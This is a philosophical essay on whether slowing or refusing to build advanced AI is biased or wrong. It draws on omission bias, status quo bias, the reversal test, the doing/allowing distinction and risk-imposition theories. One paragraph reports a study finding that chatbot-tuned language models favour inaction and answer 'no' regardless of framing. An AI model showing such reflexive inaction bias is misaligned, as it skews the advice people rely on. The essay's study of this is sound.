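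In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb dispute that such reluctance shows a general bias towards inaction. One of their concerns is that naming an acceptable death rate is complicated, and that a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be more accurate. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues offered 2,399 people such a choice in a survey described in Patient Care's *Making theoretical avian flu vaccine choices*. Doing nothing carried a 10% risk of death from flu, and the vaccine carried a 5% risk. Only 48% of those who imagined being the patient chose the vaccine, while 57% of those in the role of a parent would vaccinate the child and 63% of those in the role of a medical director would recommend it. Many people were still reluctant when the question was simpler, though fewer were when they decided for others.

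Vaccines are also a special case, because people have strong opinions about them. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, used invented stories instead. In one, an amateur called John is about to play the tennis champion Ivan Lendl, who is allergic to cayenne pepper. John either recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne or says nothing when Lendl orders it himself. Of 57 students, 65% thought John less immoral when he said nothing, and only one thought him less immoral when he recommended the dressing.

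Perhaps the students assumed that John meant more harm when he spoke. In a second experiment, Spranca and colleagues made it clear that John was about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it. Of the 33 people who agreed that his intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged speaking worse, and nobody judged silence worse. Intention seems to explain some, but not all, of the difference, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

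In the experiment most like the choice about AI, an infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. A second version swapped the two risks. Across both versions, the 48 participants rated doing nothing an average of 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. But when doing nothing was riskier, only 13% of their comparisons favoured it (when treating was riskier, 2% favoured treating). So most people leaned towards inaction, but not enough to accept an extra 5 percentage points of risk.

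Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, retested the tennis story and another story from the first experiment on 313 Americans. Each person read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare the act with the omission. Participants judged the act more immoral by slightly under half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves, someone who judged the act would give a harsher rating than someone who judged the omission about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Participants also thought the act more intentional, which may explain part of the gap.

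*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average effect of the same size, 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or fairly large. The data showed some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was stronger for moral judgement and blame than for decisions, which fits the infection experiment.

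Language models may have a stronger omission bias than people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave several models and 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. Where a moral rule conflicted with a calculation of costs and benefits, the models favoured inaction more often than the people did. A second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. If a minister asked such a model whether to pause AI development, and then whether to let it continue, it might answer "no" both times. Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The models they tested are now about two years old, so newer ones may behave differently.

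### What makes it a bias

Spranca and colleagues call a way of thinking a bias if it keeps people from achieving their own goals, including unselfish ones. By this definition, people can be biased even if they stand by their judgement after thinking it over. A parent who wants only to keep the child alive, and who believes the stated risks, makes a mistake by refusing the safer option.

There are often good reasons to judge harmful acts more harshly than omissions. Someone who fails to prevent harm may not have known about it, while someone who causes harm has usually made more effort, often has worse intentions, and may set a precedent. A developer that launches a dangerous system has probably seen its test results, whereas one that holds back can't know which pandemic its system might have stopped, so judging the launch more harshly in that case is not a bias.

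The definition also assumes that the goal is to produce the best outcome. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse in itself than allowing one has a different goal, and the experiments can't show that this view is mistaken.

Even if omission bias is purely an error, it wouldn't always favour caution about AI, because what counts as doing nothing depends on who is choosing. The bias would make Developer A too reluctant to launch a system, but it would also make a government too reluctant to stop A. An official who permits a launch that goes wrong can blame A, while an official who bans a system that would have cured cancer has nobody else to blame. In *The omission strategy* (2011), DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban propose that people choose omissions because of how others judge acts. If so, doing nothing may be a sensible way for an official to keep their job even when it protects the public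 badly.

It is also hard to show that a particular person's view of AI is biased in this way. The parents in Ritov and Baron's experiment knew both risks exactly. For AI, informed estimates of the background risk differ by a factor of nearly ten, and those of the transition risk by at least as much, so a person who opposes a launch may simply think it more dangerous than its supporters do.

### Preferring what already exists

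Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of hypothetical decisions. In one, a safety commission had to divide its budget between cars and highways. When none of the four options was described as the existing division, 18% chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on highways. When that was the existing division, 52% chose to keep it.

Across all the decisions, an option that would get a share *n* of the choices if no option were the status quo got about 0.17 + 0.83*n* when it was the status quo and 0.83*n* when another option was. So if two options would otherwise split the choices evenly, making one of them the status quo would shift the split to about 59 to 41 in its favor. The gain is largest for unpopular options. Being the status quo raises an option's share from 10% to about 25%, but from 80% to only about 83%.

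In another decision, the students could choose any amount, which makes it closer to choosing a speed for AI. They had to divide scarce water between a town and farmers, and they learned how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier amount was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. The rest of the information was the same, so about a quarter of the difference between the old allocations carried over into the new ones.

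That might be sensible if the previous commissioner knew something the students didn't. Keeping the status quo can also save money or effort, or avoid an uncertain result. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the decisions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in decisions about budgets, investments and jobs, but little or none in a choice of car colour. Switching colours takes almost no money or effort and has a predictable result, whereas a new job might mean moving house and could turn out badly. Participants may have imagined such drawbacks even when the description didn't mention them, so some of what looks like bias could be ordinary prudence.

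Status quo bias and omission bias usually push in the same direction, because keeping things as they are usually takes no action. Baron and Ritov describe an earlier experiment in which they separated the two. When people had to act to keep the status quo, they preferred to let it change, so they seemed more attached to inaction than to the status quo. Other experiments, including some in the 1994 paper, found an attachment to the status quo as well.

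With AI, status quo bias and omission bias can easily lead to opposite choices. The world doesn't have superintelligence now, but that won't last unless somebody acts, because developers are already trying to build it. Someone attached to the present state should therefore want to stop them, even though a preference for doing nothing would mean letting them continue.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias without first agreeing on all the facts. They imagine a safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent. Critics fear that more intelligent people would get bored more easily, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would then be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Nearly all the critics would say no, so they must believe that human intelligence happens to be at or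 near the best level, and that any small change in either direction would make things worse.

The reversal test applies when people think that both increasing and decreasing some quantity would be bad overall. They should explain why neither change would be an improvement, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. A quantity can usually take many values, of which only a few are better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them, unless something had put it there. The test requires people who reject both changes to give an argument, but it doesn't show that either change would be good.

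Suppose a minister opposes a tax on computing power that would slow AI development by a fifth, because it would delay cures. She also opposes a subsidy that would speed it up by a fifth, because safety research couldn't keep up. Each objection is reasonable by itself, but together they imply that today's pace is close to the best one, and she needs a reason to think so.

It is hard to see what that reason could be. The present pace depends largely on how much money investors will risk and how many advanced chips a few factories can make, and nobody chose it by weighing the cures AI might bring against the catastrophes it might cause. If interest rates had been two points higher, or ASML had built fewer chipmaking machines, AI would probably be moving more slowly, and the minister might now be defending that speed.

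The models from the previous section show what she would have to believe for today's pace to be the best one. Suppose that at this pace AI would arrive in five years, and that its transition risk falls by a tenth each year. If she cares only about people now alive, five years is the best wait only if a launch today would carry a risk of about 32%. If she cares only about humanity's survival, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, today's risk would have to be about 1.6%. If today's risk is 10%, five years is too long for people now alive and much too short for humanity's survival. She could reach five years by giving some weight to each aim, but she would have to choose the weights first, not pick them to get that answer.

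Even if today's pace were the best one, that wouldn't justify strong resistance to small changes. If outcomes change smoothly with pace, going slightly faster or slower than the best pace does little harm. In the survival example with a 1.6% risk, arriving a year early or a year late lowers humanity's chance of survival by only about 0.005 percentage points. To claim that slightly slower and slightly faster would both be disasters, the minister has to show that outcomes get sharply worse in both directions. In a close race, slowing down even a little might let a reckless rival win, but she would still have to explain why going a little faster would be so dangerous.

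Most people in the debate don't hold both of her views. Someone who wants AI to go faster passes the test, and so does someone who wants it to go slower. Bostrom and Ord apply the same reasoning to the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because it would increase parents' control over their children. He seems to think parents already have too much control, so his view may well pass. If the quantity is AI's pace, it is therefore a mistake to call supporters of a slowdown biased towards the status quo, since they want to change that pace.

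Their position looks different if we apply the reversal test to the level of AI's abilities. A supporter of a permanent halt at today's level opposes more capable systems but may not want to go back to the models of 2023, so she has to explain why progress should stop at this level. One good answer is that people have lived with today's models and know more about their dangers, while the dangers of much more capable ones are largely unknown. This justifies stopping at whatever level developers have reached, even if that level isn't ideal. The argument becomes weaker if tests show that the next model is safe.

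### The poisoned water and the chip shortage

A critic of enhancement might reply that any change in intelligence, up or down, would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord answer with a second example. A poison that can't be removed gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Bostrom and Ord argue that people should surely take it.

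Many years later the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the disaster, because the effects of the therapy are permanent. It would be absurd to pour new poison into the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, there is a strong presumption that raising it would have been good even without the poison. In what they call the double reversal test, we first imagine offsetting a change to keep things as they are, then consider whether to undo the offset when the original cause goes away.

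The test works because the status quo can mean either the present value, which people preserve by taking the therapy, or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes, which they preserve by leaving the water alone.

To apply the test to AI, suppose that an earthquake halves the world's production of AI chips for four years, and that the pace of AI progress is proportional to the supply of chips. Four years at half speed would delay AI by two years. Governments could prevent the delay by paying for new factories to replace the lost output. When the damaged factories reopen, the world would have one and a half times its original supply, and AI would progress 50% faster than before the earthquake. Should governments then close the new factories to restore the old pace?

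Someone who would build the factories and then keep them has a reason to support building them today, even without an earthquake, which challenges people who resist acceleration. Someone who would build them but later close them accepts that governments may deliberately slow AI by a third, and has to explain why the old pace deserves such protection.

Someone else might let the shortage run its course and accept a two-year delay. When it ended, they would have to choose between resuming at the old pace and going faster to recover the lost time. If a two-year pause for safety would be a disaster because patients would die in the meantime, a two-year shortage is just as bad for those patients, so the case for catching up should be as strong as the case against the pause. A person who would accept a delay caused by an earthquake but not one caused by a political decision may have a good objection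 to the politics, but they can't be objecting to the delay itself.

A hypothetical speed-up challenges people who resist slowing AI development. Suppose a new chip design would make development 50% faster, and governments cancel the increase with a tax on computing power. Some years later, manufacturers abandon the design because of a flaw, and with the tax still in force, the pace falls to two thirds of the original. Anyone who would favour the tax at first and keep it after the design is abandoned has a reason to support such a tax today.

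Neither version is as convincing as the poisoned water example. Almost everyone would take the therapy and leave the water clean, but people disagree about AI at both steps. Supporters of a pause, for example, might welcome the earthquake's effect on AI.

The years between the two steps also matter more for AI. The value of intelligence doesn't depend much on the date, but a safe speed for AI may depend on how much safety research people have done. Keeping the extra factories could be right after four more years of research even if building them today would be reckless. We could remove this difference only by supposing that nobody learned anything about safety during the shortage, and then many people might prefer to close the factories.

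### Good answers to the test

Bostrom and Ord accept that defenders of the status quo can sometimes meet the challenge, for example by pointing to the cost of changing. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. Similarly, it might be pointless to make everybody four inches taller or shorter, since clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present heights.

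Bostrom and Ord reply that the costs of raising intelligence come only once, while the benefits last. This reply is weaker for the pace of AI, which matters only until advanced AI arrives. If a slowdown would break contracts and scatter research teams, and advanced AI is only three years away, the benefits may have little time to make up for those costs. But a government that feared a 10% risk of extinction would be very unlikely to reject a slowdown that reduced the risk by several percentage points just because it meant cancelling data centres.

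Uncertainty can be another good answer to the reversal test, but only if a change is likely to lose more than it gains. Bostrom and Ord point out that unexpected results can also be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen music or medicine. It could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either, and AI could cause a loss that no unexpected benefit could repair. But if both a faster and a slower pace might lead to extinction, uncertainty alone doesn't favour the pace in between.

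The best answer to the reversal test is evidence that something has already adjusted the quantity to a good value. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body, because people with much larger or smaller hearts would have been less likely to survive. Bostrom and Ord doubt that the same is true of intelligence, partly because evolution favours having descendants rather than living well.

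Markets are the nearest equivalent for AI. Investors and customers weigh many of AI's costs and benefits, and a developer that wastes money on projects nobody wants eventually has to stop. But markets reward profit, much as evolution rewards having descendants. A developer that speeds up gains customers, while most of the added risk of catastrophe falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. This is some reason to think the market's pace is too fast for safety. A supporter of acceleration can answer that developers also capture only part of the value of a cure, which would make the market too slow. The two errors might cancel out, but someone would have to show that they do.

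The minister would have a much better answer if a regulator reviewed test results every six months and raised or lowered a limit on computing power accordingly. The current limit would then reflect evidence, and it would be reasonable to oppose sudden changes in either direction. She could also defend her country's speed relative to a rival's if peace depended on neither country getting far ahead, because speeding up or slowing down alone might then be dangerous. That argument wouldn't apply to a change that both countries made together.

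### Whether conservatism can be rational

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel argues that preferring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. If rationality only requires acting on your own desires, a desire to keep things as they are is no more irrational than any other. If rationality instead requires responding to what is really valuable, Nebel thinks there may be good reason to favour valuable things that already exist.

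G. A. Cohen had defended this second idea in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), arguing that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, a town might refuse to replace a medieval church with a finer new one, even if it doesn't believe the old church is the best possible building. Cohen didn't think this reason always outweighs others, and it applies only to things that have value, so it doesn't justify keeping an injustice merely because it is old.

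This is a real answer to the reversal test. The townspeople could oppose making the church taller or shorter without claiming that its height is ideal, because either change would spoil the building they value. Bostrom and Ord restrict their argument to judging consequences and set aside what a person merely likes, but Cohen claims that the loss of the church is bad in itself, so it belongs among the consequences.

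AI's present pace is much harder to defend in this way, because people don't cherish a rate of change. Cohen's argument could protect valued things that rapid change might destroy, such as a craft, a language or a form of government. This is a reason to slow AI down, or to shield particular parts of life from it, not to keep the speed that interest rates and chip factories happen to have produced. But the people now alive are also irreplaceable, so a conservative of Cohen's kind could not dismiss deaths during a delay on the grounds that other people will be born later.

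Clarke (2016) accepts more of the test but wants to limit it. He argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of it and clarify the burden of proof, that they overlooked one way of meeting this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. Bostrom and Ord apply it only to quantities that can vary continuously, and say that it gives a less definite result for large changes than for small ones. It would be a coincidence if today's exact pace of AI development were the best, but much less of one if the best pace were somewhere between a complete halt and ten times today's speed. So a minister who rejects both extremes doesn't yet have to justify that position.

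The pace of AI also has several parts, which can move in different directions. A government could slow the training of the most powerful models while speeding up the use of existing ones in hospitals and spending more on safety research. Someone who opposes changing "the pace of AI" in either direction may want several changes that roughly cancel out. A critic should apply the reversal test to each change separately before accusing her of bias.

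## Whether refusing to build imposes a risk on others

If the moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one were only a bias, slowing AI down could be as bad as killing. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reached that conclusion in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. 404 Media quoted him as saying that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and that a death "is a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but people kept that AI from existing. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death he thinks AI could fix.

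His claim needs an argument like this one:

1. Advanced AI would prevent some deaths.
2. If people slow AI down, some of those deaths will happen.
3. Letting people die when you could have saved them is as bad as killing them.
4. So slowing AI down is as bad as killing.

A reply in Fortune (2023) raised the possibility that AI might end lives, and the question of whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. Refusing to build AI also leads to no deaths unless the refusal delays AI. And murder normally requires an intention to kill, which supporters of a pause don't have.

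A more careful version of the argument, which avoids these objections, is that a developer who refuses to build may expose people to a greater risk of death without their consent, just as a developer who builds may. If the refusal does delay AI, and AI would have saved more people than it killed, the refuser's main defence is that failing to protect people differs from endangering them.

Andreessen's wording fits a ban better than a refusal, since a developer that declines to build AI hasn't prevented anyone else's AI from existing. A ban may also be worse than a refusal, because it blocks help that others would have given.

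### Doing harm and allowing it

The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined two cases in which you are racing to save five people from drowning. In both, one other person will die if you keep going, and the five will die if you stop. Most people think you should keep going if that means driving past someone else who is drowning, but stop if it means driving over someone who is stuck on a narrow path.

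According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot explained such differences by asking who started the harmful events. The water was already threatening the person you passed, but you would start the events that killed the person on the path. Foot thought people have a right not to be interfered with and a usually weaker right to be helped.

On Foot's account, if A builds a system that designs and releases a virus, A has started the events that kill people. If A refuses to build the system and a terrorist releases a virus it would have stopped, A has only failed to interrupt what the terrorist started.

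Warren Quinn distinguished doing harm from allowing it by whether your most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. He also counted an object's action as yours if you let it happen because it serves your purposes. Suppose you are on a train that is about to hit someone, and you don't stop it because you want to get where it is going. Quinn thought that you kill that person. By the same reasoning, a developer that left a dangerous system running because it earned money would be doing harm, not just allowing it.

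Quinn also tried to explain why the right against harm should be stronger. He argued that if other people could destroy your body whenever they would gain more than you would lose, it would belong to the community and not to you. Fiona Woollard added that your body and belongings aren't yours either if you must use them whenever somebody else needs them. Ownership therefore supports both a rule against doing harm and a permission to allow some harm.

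The permission seems weaker for a company than for a person. Unlike taking someone's kidney, requiring A to use a tenth of its computing power for medical research would not invade anybody's body. But the rule against doing harm still applies to A in full, because that rule protects the victims.

Withdrawing help is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm than never providing it. Jeff McMahan argues that removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if you provided it yourself and it either still needs your help or isn't working yet. A company that stopped running its outbreak-detection system on its own servers would therefore be allowing the deaths that followed, but it would be doing harm if it remotely disabled copies that hospitals were running without its help. Refusing to build the system would count as allowing harm, because an unbuilt system isn't protecting anyone yet.

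### Kagan's and Bennett's attacks

Shelly Kagan challenged defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm to say what it is. One possible test, whether the harm would have happened if you had never existed, wrongly counts some cases of letting someone die as killing. Suppose a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king killed him, although he only let him die. A developer that hired the best researchers and then stopped work would be in a similar position, since the researchers might have built AI elsewhere if the developer had never existed.

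If we ask only whether the harm would have happened had you behaved differently, we lose the distinction between killing and letting die, because anyone who lets a stranger drown has then killed him. Kagan's examples work against tests of this kind, but they don't refute Foot, who asked where the harmful events began.

Jonathan Bennett proposed a precise test for whether someone makes a harm happen or only allows it, and concluded that the difference has no moral importance in itself. Roughly, you make a harm happen if most of the ways you could have behaved would not have led to it. If A's launch causes an AI catastrophe, A makes it happen, because most of what A could have done instead, such as selling spreadsheets or closing down, would not have caused one. A only allows the deaths from the terrorist's virus, since few of its options would have prevented them.

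Bennett thought killing usually seems worse than letting someone die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that the two are equally bad when they are equally easy to avoid and nothing else differs. He saw no reason to care how many alternatives there were. His view would excuse most refusals to build, since a safe system takes years of work and billions of dollars. But a developer that had finished a system and had strong evidence that it was safe would not have this excuse for withholding it, because releasing it would be easy.

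Bennett's test gives odd results in some cases. Suppose that dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves, and that any movement will prevent this. Bennett's test implies that if Henry lies still, he makes Bill's death happen. Most people would say that he lets Bill die, so Bennett may have shown only that his own version of the distinction is unimportant.

Frances Kamm gives a reason to think that killing is worse than letting die. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you could turn it towards five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, you could do either, but clearly you must not turn the trolley. Likewise, a launch that would kill exactly as many people as it saved would be wrong. Kamm's case doesn't show how many extra lives a launch would have to save to be permissible.

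The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not make every refusal innocent. James Rachels described a man who comes to drown his young cousin in the bath, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and watches him die. This man seems as wicked as one who holds the boy under. Quinn answers that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act, while blame depends much more on motive and expected harm. A developer that withheld a safe cure to drive up its price could deserve as much blame as one that launched recklessly.

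### When an act imposes a risk

Foot's drivers know who will die, but a developer mostly knows only how likely harm is. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether, when a harm would violate someone's rights, imposing even a slight risk of that harm violates them too. If it always did, nobody could drive without violating other people's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that requiring everyone's actual consent would be no better, because any resident of a town could then veto everybody else's driving.

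*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to keep a right against risk without forbidding everyday activities. The right could apply only above some threshold of risk, or people could infringe it if they paid compensation. Neither helps an AI developer much, because even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is far above the risk of an ordinary car journey, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

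Sven Ove Hansson proposes that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, but that fair exchanges can override it. For example, you may expose me to the risk of your driving because I may do the same to you, and we both benefit from a world with cars. Most people can't expose A to anything like the risk that A's system creates for them, so what they get in exchange would have to be the system's benefits. A launch that endangered a farmer in Malawi as much as A's shareholders, but gave her none of the new medicines, would not be a fair exchange. Refusing to build doesn't require one, because the danger she already faces doesn't come from A's actions.

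John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* compares risking someone's life to laying a trap. Even if you never step in the trap, it makes one of your options unsafe and so reduces your freedom. On this view, a developer lays a trap if it launches a dangerous AI system, but only leaves older traps in place if it refuses. Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for Jotwell, objects with the case of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could kill her at any time, whatever she does, so the surgeon hasn't made any particular choice less safe, but he has clearly wronged her. An AI system that might kill everyone is more like the sponge than the trap, because nobody could avoid it by choosing differently. Oberdiek's theory therefore doesn't seem to explain most of what would be wrong with launching it.

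### Three baselines

To say that a refusal raises someone's risk, we have to choose a baseline to compare it with. Suppose Maria has a 1% chance of dying this year. If A launched its system, better medicine would cut this to 0.7%, but the system would add a 0.1% chance of killing her, for a total of 0.8%. These invented figures favour Andreessen, because they make launching safer for Maria.

One baseline for measuring the risk A imposes is what would have happened if A had acted differently. Maria's risk would have been 0.2 points lower if A had launched, so A's refusal seems to impose that much risk on her. But if B launches an equally good system at the same moment, A's refusal makes no difference to her risk. This baseline also gives the wrong answer when B is about to launch an equally dangerous system, because it implies that A's launch would impose no risk on anyone. The philosopher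 Frances Howard-Snyder gives the example of an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. He killed the prisoner even though a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed home sick.

"Otherwise" is also ambiguous. Kamm's baseline for doing and allowing is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. Refusing to build AI is not an intervention, so by that baseline it imposes no risk on others.

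If we compare Maria's risk with what it was before, A's refusal imposes no risk on her, because her risk was 1% before A refused and is 1% afterwards. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends a comparison with the past as one part of a theory of harm, and argues that it is more plausible than the better-known comparison with what would have happened otherwise. However, a comparison with the past isn't enough by itself. If viruses become easier to design and Maria's risk rises to 1.2% next year, she will be worse off than before, but A won't have caused the increase.

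Whether A imposes a risk on Maria may depend on what she is entitled to. If she is entitled only not to be endangered by A, launching the system would impose a 0.1% risk on her, even though her total risk falls, and refusing to launch it would impose none. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation improves her chances. But if the public had paid for the system in return for a promise to release it, refusing would deprive Maria of protection she had a right to.

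| Baseline | A refuses and nobody else builds | A refuses and B launches an equally good system | A launches and nobody else would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have happened if A had chosen otherwise | Risk up 0.2 points | No change | Risk down 0.2 points |
| Maria's risk before | No change | Down 0.2 points, because of B | Down 0.2 points |
| Her right not to be endangered by A | No risk imposed | No risk imposed | 0.1% risk imposed |
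| A right to the system's protection | 0.2 points of protection withheld | Nothing lost | Nothing withheld |

Kamm observes that a person you let die loses only the life they would have had with your help, whereas killing usually takes a life the victim had independently of you. Maria's 99% chance of surviving the year didn't depend on A's help. This makes entitlement the most convincing baseline, but it also creates a problem for Andreessen's argument, because on that baseline a refusal wrongs Maria only if A already owed her the system. A critic therefore can't prove that A has a duty to build by claiming that refusing imposes a risk.

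### The paralysis argument

A strict rule against doing harm has a strange consequence if we count everything our actions cause. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, give the example of driving to buy milk. Your car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. The new person will affect other people, and some of their descendants will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, while others will prevent fatal accidents.

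An act that saves as many lives as it takes can still be wrong if harming someone is worse than benefiting someone is good. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine enchanted dice that are about as likely to save a life as to kill someone. You would get a dollar for rolling them, but on standard views that forbid doing harm, you shouldn't. If every trip to the shop carries similar chances of saving or killing someone, these views imply that you should stay at home and do as little as possible. Since this is absurd, MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that the usual view must change in some way.

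MacAskill and Mogensen dispute the reply that unforeseeable effects don't count. They argue that no single probability can be the threshold below which we may ignore a harm, because a chance too small to matter when one life is at stake might matter a great deal when a million are.

Another reply is that you aren't responsible for harm that results from other people's later free choices. They respond with the example of an arms dealer who is asked to sell weapons to a murderous dictator. He should refuse, even though the dictator will choose whether to use the weapons and another dealer would supply them. Similarly, a developer that sells a dangerous system to a careless customer couldn't escape responsibility by pointing to the customer's choices.

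Unruh replies in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when your behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk in advance. For example, nobody can point to a person whose prospects get worse because you bought milk. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar idea by imagining an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian if stopping would cost more lives on board. Everyone in a town might be safer overall if the town bought this ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong.

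Unruh's reply seems right about the milk example, but it does little to defend a developer. A launch with a 10% chance of catastrophe foreseeably endangers everybody. A could defend it as a good bet for each person only by showing that it makes nobody's overall prospects worse. By Bostrom's formula, a launch at a 20% risk would benefit many old people at the expense of the young. Even a launch that improved everyone's prospects would resemble the ambulance example.

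The paralysis argument doesn't favour refusing, either. If A stops building AI, its researchers will take other jobs and drive to other offices, and different people will be born as a result. These unknown effects give us no reason to prefer building or refusing, so we have to judge both by the effects A can foresee.

MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future. An effort to prevent human extinction could then be permissible despite its unknown side effects. But a developer who builds AI to prevent pandemics and one who holds back to prevent an AI catastrophe could both claim that their choice is permissible on these grounds.

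### Whether governments can merely allow harm

Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that governments can't rely on the distinction between acts and omissions, even if individuals can. They assume for the sake of argument that each execution deters perhaps eighteen murders. On that assumption, a state that abolishes the death penalty can't say that it merely failed to act, because a state always has some policy towards murder, and this one has chosen a policy under which more innocent people die.

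On this view, a government chooses an AI policy whether it bans large training runs, licenses them or leaves developers alone. If it leaves a developer alone and the developer's system kills people, officials can't excuse themselves by saying they did nothing. If they impose a ban and it delays a cure, they also have to answer for the patients who died because of the delay.

Critics reply that the state can still cause some deaths and only allow others. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments have special duties but denies that failing to deter a murder is morally equivalent to carrying out an execution. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that the logic of equating the two would also justify any state injustice expected to prevent more injustice than it caused.

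In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee agrees that governments can't avoid acting, but says that Sunstein and Vermeule attack the wrong distinction. Someone can allow harm through an action, so showing that the state always acts doesn't show that it always does the harm. Lee adds that their argument has implausible implications. The US Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next decade to the repeal. If Congress killed those people, it might have a moral duty to set an absurdly low speed limit. Sunstein and Vermeule could answer that a government may weigh lives against time and freedom, but they would then have to explain why it may not also give weight to a rule against killing.

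Lee doesn't think the distinction is enough to excuse the state. He imagines a prison guard who will free five children if a woman shoots another prisoner. Refusing is much harder to defend if the children are her own, because she has a duty to protect them. Even so, a father may not kill a stranger to get organs for his five children. Like a parent, a government owes its people protection, so it needs a better excuse than a company does for leaving them in danger. But that duty doesn't permit every means of protecting them. A government that launched its own risky AI to cure cancer would still be creating a new danger, whereas one that declined to fund such a project would be allowing an existing danger, cancer, to continue.

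Sunstein and Vermeule also simply assume a number of lives saved. No official has a comparable figure for a month's delay in AI.

### Precaution against both risks

The precautionary principle often gives governments a reason to act before they have such figures. In international treaties and European law, the principle is that governments may, and often should, act against a danger to health or the environment that scientists reasonably suspect but haven't proved. This seems to support holding AI back.

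Sunstein and Vermeule point out that the precautionary principle can work in both directions. Opponents of the death penalty say that a state shouldn't wait for conclusive evidence before ending a punishment that can't be shown to deter. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest that a state with inconclusive evidence that executions save lives likewise shouldn't wait for conclusive evidence before using them. Sunstein has argued more generally that a precaution against one risk can create another. If officials reasonably suspect both that AI could cause a catastrophe and that a delay would leave people exposed to a pandemic that AI could have stopped, the advice to take precautions supports both pausing and not pausing.

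Engineers who think an aeroplane's engine may be faulty should delay the flight, since the passengers will lose only a few hours if the engine is sound. If the plane is evacuating people from a wildfire, the engineers have to compare the chance that the engine fails with the chance that the fire arrives first. For humanity's survival, the earlier estimates of background risk suggest that there is plenty of time to check whether AI is safe, although Andreessen writes as if the danger of waiting were immediate. The comparison is much closer for a patient who will die this year without a new drug.

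### A company, a regulator and a voter

Suppose a company refuses to build AI, a regulator bans everyone from building it for a year, and a voter supports the ban.

| View | The company | The regulator | The voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes matter | Responsible for any net loss of life that its refusal causes | Right if the ban saves more lives than it costs | Should back the ban on the same condition |
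| Doing harm is worse than allowing it | Allows harm but imposes no risk | Allows disease to continue, but also stops others from helping | Shares responsibility for what the ban does |
| Risks need a fair exchange | Needs no exchange, since it creates no new risk | Should share out the costs and benefits of delay fairly | Should ask whether the sick could accept the terms |
| Governments have no omissions | Not affected | Must count deaths from delay as fully as deaths from AI | Should hold permission and prohibition to the same standard |

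The company has the strongest defence. Its refusal to build AI is morally equivalent to launching it only if outcomes alone matter, and only if the refusal delays AI and leads to more deaths than it prevents.

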